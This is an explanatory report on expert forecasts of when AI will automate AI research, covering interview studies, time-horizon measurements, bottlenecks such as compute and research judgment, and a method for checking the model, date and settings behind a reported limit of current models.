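# When AI will automate AI research: expert views, and how to recheck reports of what current models cannot do

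## What a report on current models is, and why forecasts depend on it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of the people who develop AI models, from helping with coding to running whole research projects. Some of it has already happened. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Many people want to know when AI will be able to do the rest, because systems that could do all of this work could build better AI systems, which would do it faster still. Forecasts of when that will happen depend partly on what researchers and engineers say today's models can and cannot do.

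One such statement comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, most of them at AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. In four of the interviews, participants described AI systems that could handle software engineering tasks of about one to two hours, and expected later systems to handle research projects of 40 hours or more. One researcher at an AI company thought you could predict when systems would reach 40 hours: "Maybe we need another five doublings."

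This was a fair picture at the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That means it succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. This length had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). At that rate, five more doublings would take until 2028. Progress then sped up. On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), they show that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can finish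 tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough, but most of the five doublings seem to have taken about a year.

The statement from 2025 is far out of date by that measure, but still about right by another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, complete research tasks for its own staff without help. For October, it gives 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So on everyday work inside OpenAI, the length at which agents succeed half the time is still somewhere around two hours. A forecaster who comes across "one to two hours" in December 2026 cannot tell which of these measures to compare it with, because it comes with no model, no success rate and no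 indication of whether the tasks were tidy test problems or real work.

### What there is to automate

Much of AI research is trying to make one more improvement to a company's main model. Someone has an idea, say a change to the training data, and decides whether it is worth testing. They write the code, launch a training run and watch it for faults. Then they work out whether the result is real and would hold at a larger scale. OpenAI said in an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process.

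Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a detailed list of these tasks in 2026 because the standard US catalogue of occupations was too coarse. The catalogue's first task for research computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," which could cover almost anything they do. Epoch AI's list groups the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

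The detail matters because models do much better at some parts of this work than at others, so it can be fair to say both that AI can do research tasks and that it cannot. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

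Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought generating ideas is easy and the hard part is telling good ones from bad. A year later, models still seemed weak at this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

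Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path to full automation, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. At first AI is a tool that speeds researchers up, and they check everything it does. Next it becomes a collaborator that handles whole sub-tasks while people set the direction. Finally, at full automation, AI systems run complete research cycles by themselves. The boundaries are loose. One participant described the tool stage as a coding assistant that made him five times faster, and the collaborator stage as one that made him three to five times faster. Still, OpenAI's September post seems to describe the collaborator stage. According to the post, people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed at least one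 human intervention.

### Some terms

A capability snapshot is a statement of what certain models can or cannot do in certain settings on a certain date. "One to two hours" is an example, and Field and colleagues use the word "snapshot" for their findings as a whole. A reported limit is a practitioner's statement that models cannot do something, or cannot do it reliably. A current example is OpenAI's statement in its November report that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, as described in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

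The as-of date of such a statement is the date when someone used or tested the models behind it, which can be much earlier than the publication date. The interview paper is dated 2026 but describes systems from mid-2025, so a reader who goes by the paper's date would apply that description to models released months later.

The frontier model is the most capable model available to a given group at a given date. An internal model is one that a company uses but has not released, so the frontier inside a company can be ahead of the public one.

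Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and effort that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. It includes the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, such as running code, reading the error message and trying again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds that ordinary programmers use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The time horizon summarizes one kind of benchmark result as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which readers often mistake for how long an AI system can work alone. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour task half the time. On tasks that take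 people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, rather than employees who know the code.

### How a snapshot goes out of date

A report on current models most obviously goes out of date when a better model appears. AI companies release models every few weeks or months, and academic papers take much longer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), by Gringras and Salahshoor, examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models. It found that the median paper tested a model about 10 points behind the best public one at the time of the test on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for general capability. For comparison, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months apart,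 and their scores differ by only about three-quarters as much. The 10-point figure is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and whose model has an ECI score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

A snapshot can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because somebody finds better elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on clinical diagnosis with reasoning switched off and no tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis." Neither mentions the settings, which may have caused the failure. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that METR found that differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between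 model versions on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

An old report may still be correct, because a newer model with better tools might fail in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth," and they did not rerun any of the tests.

In the remaining case, the speaker never had access to the best model, so the report was already out of date when they gave it. This has become a serious problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that the company finished training between July and October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these models are better than any the public has seen. RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development.

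Access to internal models changed the conclusion as well as the scores. With those models in the data, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Half of the 20 interviewees who took a clear position in 2025 had expected companies to keep models of this kind to themselves.

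### From a limit to a forecast

"Models cannot plan a research project" is a statement about current models. To forecast from it that models will not plan research projects before 2030, you also need a reason why the limit should last or an estimate of how fast it is weakening. One interviewee, a PhD student, offered a reason. He argued that it is very hard to evaluate whether a model's ideas are any good, because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field. That argument might still hold for a better model, but a failed attempt from last spring is much weaker evidence of a lasting limit once a better model is out.

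When a report gives the limit as a number, its effect on a forecast can be calculated. Suppose a milestone requires a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal gives from METR's November update. If today's horizon is H hours, the wait is 3.6 × log₂(160/H) months. Starting from METR's 40 hours, a working week, the wait is two doublings, or about seven months. Starting from the roughly two hours in OpenAI's everyday work, it is more than six doublings, or nearly two years. The two calculations differ only in the starting horizon. Neither result is a forecast to adopt, partly because the two measures may grow at different rates.

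Errors in a report on current models can make a forecast too slow or too fast. An outdated limit makes it too slow, as happened to Cotra. On January 14, 2026, when the leading model on METR's list was Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. By March 5 Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of about a working week falls between her two guesses, close to the 40 hours that was her 80th percentile in January. So her first guess was too low and, with a few weeks of the year left and a changed set of tasks, the correction looks too high.

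If a report exaggerates what a model did, forecasts based on it will be too fast. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is now the main problem. Forecasters extend a line through benchmark results, he says, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks on real work. METR partly agrees. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and its researchers found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. The gap between a working week and two hours suggests that Naam is right at least about the current level. The trend is harder to judge. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but also that the company warned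 part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

People's impressions of their own work can mislead in the same direction. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both numbers could be accurate, because they measure different things, but a forecaster who used 12 as the speed-up in AI progress would overestimate it by a factor of six. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had already warned about such evidence, criticizing a staff survey for its sample size and framing.

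Before using a reported limit, a forecaster needs to find the model, date and settings behind it, judge whether it was accurate at the time, and decide whether to recheck it by testing later models or using better elicitation. After a recheck, the forecaster should track the same capability over time before changing the forecast.

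## What experts say about when AI will automate AI research

Since 2023, researchers have used surveys, interviews, workshops and forecasting exercises to ask AI experts when AI will automate AI research. The answers vary widely. Different models were available when the experts were asked, and they were often answering different questions.

### Early answers

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the best public model, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers and asked, among other things, when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job. In Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), predictions for automating all of a researcher's tasks ranged from years to centuries. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that a large proportion of experts thought AI would probably be able to automate AI research this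 century, which is too vague to build a forecast on.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024 and published the interviews a year later. It asked how fast AI progress would be once AI research was fully automated, not when that would happen. In its scenario, 30 AI copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much mental labor. Computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought AI progress might then be between two and 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five, and another expected 60 years of progress to take three.

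In Epoch AI's interviews, which Owen published in August 2024, eight researchers said what they expected over the next five years, most with low confidence. Two thought that by around 2029, AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of the researchers' current work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between.

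All eight agreed that automating engineering, such as coding and debugging, would be the main way AI sped up research in those five years, but they disagreed about when this would happen. Owen also showed them sample tests, such as changing one component of a model and measuring the effect. Six said that AI that could pass the tests would automate a substantial part of their working hours, and six doubted that AI would pass them soon. On coding, the two optimists were closer to the truth. By September 2026, some research staff at leading companies were leaving all of their coding to AI, according to Chan and colleagues.

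### The workshop and the forecasting pilot of 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. AI company staff, academics, government officials and forecasters attended. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and very advanced AI. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

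The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the work, and the productivity boost rises from perhaps 20% to 10 times, then 100 times. Any remaining bottlenecks soon give way.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the work, but each advance takes more effort than the last, and capabilities level off early.
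- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some activities, such as writing code, while others stay at human speed and limit the whole.
- **Expanding pie.** Research may go very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

Evidence about the progress of automation may not settle which view is right. For example, models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the screen. Similarly, when AI takes over more tasks, the fast group sees a step toward automating the rest, and the slow group can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check. Still, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, is possible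 and that people should prepare for it.

In a forecasting pilot published that August, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds, gave 8%. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

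The test result would have more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate and hardly changed the experts'. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research work, because many of them already expected that by 2027. The pilot asked about a threefold acceleration, well above what most people expected in the near term. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic that November was about 1.9 times.

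### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues ran the largest of the interview studies. They invited 182 researchers in 2025, and 25 agreed. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement," eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five were in other industry jobs or at nonprofits. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

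Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. These judgments are about how bad automation could be, so someone who expects it in 2040 could share them.

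None of the standard interview questions were about the year. The study's closest result on timing is whether participants saw a clear path to automation. In a later essay, the lead author reports that 12 of the 21 participants who took a clear position expected current trends in making models larger and better to continue until AI could match human AI researchers (Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*). The other nine saw major obstacles that would need a breakthrough, for example in memory or creativity. The company researcher who expected a 40-hour time horizon after five more doublings planned on one doubling every four months, which would have meant reaching 40 hours in about the spring of 2027.

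Most participants accepted that AI can help improve AI, but they were much less sure that each improvement would make the next one come faster. Sixteen expressed doubts about this at some point, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while university researchers held a wide range of views, and several saw major obstacles. Participants offered three explanations. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. Company researchers have also repeatedly watched models beat expectations, and one said that the arguments for a slowdown "just turned out to be false." Finally, companies answer to investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

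University culture probably matters as well. A professor said skepticism is part of academic culture, and a PhD student said talking about an intelligence explosion could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Company researchers said their leaders raise the subject.

A forecaster should discount the company researchers' view if self-selection or hype explains the split, but give it extra weight if the split comes from their seeing the models earlier. The interviews don't provide a way to tell these explanations apart. Events since then favor the company researchers' view of how fast models would improve at coding, but are not yet much evidence about whether improvements will compound.

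The sample was not random. People who have published on recursive self-improvement, or whom colleagues recommend as having thought deeply about it, probably take the idea more seriously than most AI researchers do. The "20 of 25" result therefore can't be generalized to AI researchers as a whole, and Field and colleagues say they make no claim about a consensus.

The counts also depend on how the researchers sorted the transcripts. Field developed the categories alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and classified the participant's position for the charts, including the one on the path to automation. The totals are hard to reconcile in at least one place. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced research models increasingly for internal use, but in the chart, 10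 of 20 expected this and six had mixed views. A difference as small as 12 versus 10 of 21, for example, should not change anyone's forecast.

### Opinion in 2026

By the spring of 2026, some people inside AI companies thought AI could already automate part of AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued from published papers and released products that everything needed to automate the engineering side of building today's AI systems is in place (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). He was less definite about finding new research directions, writing that models may become creative enough to replace human researchers at this if current trends continue.

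Company employees then warned in an open statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing it. Field counted 1,224 signatories in August, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Clark puts the number at about 1,337, perhaps from another date. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The phrase "could be close" does not specify a date or a probability. But people who only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to ask for help in slowing down, so the statement is some evidence that the worry is sincere.

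In September, Chan and colleagues tentatively extended recent trends and estimated that, by mid-2028, AI will be able to automate AI research projects that last months. They also say that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist.

On November 5, METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which it attributed mostly to AI. Several forecasters then moved their predicted dates earlier. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. According to its update, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, all of its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all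 white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He was speaking for himself on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, as quoted in Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He had changed his mind in the preceding two months because of how well AI was doing on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of the data from Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence (Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)).

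Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He learned little from the METR report because he already believed what the companies were telling the public.

The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* reports that Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In an August interview with Greenblatt, Patel had split the case for fast progress into three claims, and someone can accept one and reject the next. The first is that AI research is easy to check, so AI can learn to do it. The second is that automating it would give four or five years of progress in one year. The third is that the resulting system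 could then do almost any job.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and think it might automate AI research. They do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. They also think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how soon the effects are felt.

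These opinions are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Cotra all draw on the same METR report, and Mother Jones notes that the people most worried about extreme risks are a small community and that Christiano and Cotra are married to each other.

### Which milestone people mean

The table lists the main answers by the date people gave them or, if that is unknown, the date of publication. On most of these dates, two or three leading public models were close in capability, so the table names one of them. In November 2026, several forecasters relied on METR's findings about unreleased models, so the public model listed for that date understates what they knew.

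| Date | Who | A leading public model | Question or milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Thousands of AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | GPT-4 | When AI can do all of an AI researcher's tasks | Years to centuries |
| March 2024 | Five company researchers (Forethought) | Claude 3 Opus | How fast AI progress would be after full automation | 2 to 20 times as fast |
| Published August 2024 | Eight researchers (Owen) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Effect of AI on their work over five years | From modest help to half or more of the work |
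| July 2025 | CSET workshop (Toner and colleagues) | OpenAI's o3 | How far and how fast automation will go | Two opposed groups |
| Published August 2025 | Experts and superforecasters (METR) | GPT-5 | Chance of six years of progress in two | 20% and 8% |
| August–September 2025 | 25 researchers (Field and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Whether current trends lead to AI that matches human AI researchers | Yes, according to 12 of 21 |
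| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | GPT-6 Astra | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | GPT-6 Astra | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | GPT-6 Astra | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
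| November 2026 | Dwarkesh Patel | GPT-6 Astra | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

Only the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz address the same milestone, and their answers are fairly close. Many of the other answers could all be true. For example, someone could believe that AI can already do the engineering (Clark), will handle research projects lasting months by mid-2028 (Chan and colleagues) and will match the best experts everywhere by 2030 (Patel).

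The definition makes a big difference. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, a wording kept broad to avoid steering the participants. An earlier definition, by the researcher Daniel Eth, required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a company developing such models. AI arguably met the broad definition by 2025, when company staff were already using it for much of their coding, but it has not yet met Eth's.

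Some predictions don't clearly define their milestone. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction more precise, then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The AI Futures Project gives a higher chance, 35–65%, that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, even though that is a harder milestone. The two forecasts disagree, at least if Alexander would still give the same numbers after the METR report.

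Alexander also distinguishes the date when AI could do these jobs from the date when it does half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the gap will be under ten years. Mowshowitz lists several other things people may mean by a timeline, such as when people are no longer involved in AI research, or when their decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Milestones are also hard to connect to measurements. The AI Futures Project defines the automated coder, a milestone before the superhuman researcher, as the point at which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was mid-2028. The project used to derive such dates from METR's time horizons, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which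 time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Two people who extend the same trend will therefore get different years if they choose different time horizons for the milestone.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about what would hold AI research back once AI can do much of the work.

### Compute for experiments

AI research needs both researchers and compute, the chips on which companies train models and run experiments. A company with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before could think up far more experiments than it could run. Most of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought compute would be the main limit. One said it already was, because a backlog of experiments is waiting for chips. Compute also came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. Alexander expects a worldwide compute shortage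 around 2028, which could slow progress more than he assumes.

The usual reply is that better researchers would waste less compute. They could pick better experiments, avoid subtle bugs, stop failing runs early and test ideas on small models. The Forethought interviewees disagreed widely about how much this would help. One estimated that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would bring a gain of 15–20%, while another estimated a tenfold gain.

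Much depends on whether results from small models hold in large ones, and sometimes they don't. One interviewee pointed out that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2, an early small model, although it works on GPT-3. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data available suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to. Extrapolation from very small experiments already works in some cases, and AI researchers might get better at it.

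### Data

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text for training to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028. Human experts can write training examples, but these may teach little to a model that is already better than the experts. Data came up as a limit in five of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and one company researcher thought it determines how far self-improvement can go.

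In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results. AI research suits this method quite well, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the new model is better. Field gives this as one reason to expect AI to improve faster at AI research than at other work.

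This reply is weaker for other fields because a biology experiment, for example, can take months and may give an unclear answer. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company could automate its own research and still lack the data to make the resulting system useful elsewhere. That lack of data would delay milestones such as Patel's, which covers every field, but not the automation of AI research.

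### Research judgment

The hardest part of AI research to automate may be choosing which ideas to pursue, partly because there is no set of correct answers to train on. The PhD student who said that nobody can recognize a field-changing idea in advance also told Field and colleagues that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas in research a few exceptional ideas matter enormously.

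Amdahl's law, the source of one of the CSET workshop's four pictures, shows how a small remainder of human work could limit the overall speedup. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. For example, if AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the process takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it is about nine times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the process would be only ten times as fast.

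The reply is that the human share will not stay at 10%. If it falls to 1%, the maximum speedup rises to 100 times, and faster progress on the automated 99% may itself reduce the remaining human share. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, provided it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. They also say there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

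There is some evidence that AI could acquire research judgment. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But models did badly when METR asked them to design tests.

AI might also need less judgment than people do. A professor who saw a clear path to automation described automated research as a huge search through the choices that go into building a model, with each round's results guiding the next. But trying many more options takes many more experiments, so this approach reduces the need for judgment only if there is enough compute.

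### Whether the gains compound

Once AI does the research, more efficient AI software also means a larger research workforce, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. Those copies can then improve the software again. But good ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this cycle. Economists compare the two effects using a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles.

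If AI did all the research, the pace of progress would depend on *r*. If *r* is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, which more than doubles the AI workforce, so progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and below 1 it slows down. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

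"Nothing else" leaves out compute, data, judgment and training time, which can be three months or more for a large model. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much improvement this allows. The estimates of *r* are also uncertain and come from a period when people did the research. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains so far are too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

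Christiano takes Anthropic's data as a sign that limits such as scarce compute and harder problems have not yet stopped progress from speeding up. He says the pace there seems to have roughly doubled, even after any slowdown they caused. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

OpenAI, by contrast, found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. Naam adds that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Skeptics also point out that the gains of recent years came with huge increases in spending and compute, which may not continue.

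The difference between the two companies may be real, or it may come from how each was measured. Even if METR's figure for Anthropic is right, a company that becomes twice as fast and stays there has had one large gain, which is what you would expect from Amdahl's law. In an intelligence explosion, the speed-up would keep growing, and a single estimate cannot show whether that is happening. A second estimate from Anthropic, made the same way a few months later, would be more informative than the first.

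## Finding the model, date and settings behind a reported limit

To judge or recheck a reported limit, you need eight facts about what was tried: the exact model, the as-of date, the kind of access, the reasoning setting, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the human comparison. News stories and quotations rarely include more than one or two of these, so the first step is to find the paper, interview or post where the claim first appeared. In a paper, most of these facts are in the methods section and appendices rather than the abstract. Asking the author is often quicker than working them out. If a fact is still missing, it is better to record the range of possibilities than a single best guess, which can soon be mistaken for something the source reported.

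### The model

The best evidence of which model was tested is the identifier that programmers use to request it from the company. For example, gpt-5.4-mini specifies both the generation and the small version, while "GPT-5" could mean several models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives an identifier for every model in its tests, along with the reasoning effort and a cap on the length of answers. It lists GPT-5 as a January 2026 release, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. An experiment dated from that list could be off by five months, so it's safer to check release dates against the company's announcement.

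A claim about "frontier models" is also incomplete without the models' names. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared how well models detect anxiety in social media posts. With the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.812, so whether it beats a frontier model depends on which of the two it is compared with.

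The hardest case is a source that only mentions "ChatGPT," because ChatGPT has run many models, and free and paying users often get different ones. Guessing the model from the date works badly. As a check on their audit of published papers, Gringras and Salahshoor tried assuming that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-4o in any test after May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released that model. In 46 of 75 such papers whose full text named an OpenAI model, the researchers had used one older than GPT-4o.

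### When the model changes but the name does not

Even a correct name may not identify the model, because companies update models without renaming them. This caused a well-known dispute. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version was much worse at recognizing prime numbers. The June version also made more formatting mistakes in code but was better at questions that require combining several facts. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

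Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that people had misread the paper. A model can have a capability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite," so both seemed to be guessing. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the drop in accuracy disappeared.

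The abstract now reports 84% accuracy at telling primes from composites in March and 51% in June. If half the numbers were prime, a model could get about 50% by always giving the same answer, so the June result still looks like guessing. The March result looks better than that, so the objection doesn't explain the whole drop. But the drop may apply only to that prompt. In an October summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability, though users needed slightly different prompts to get the same performance.

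OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might get worse after an update, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here" (Willison, 2023).

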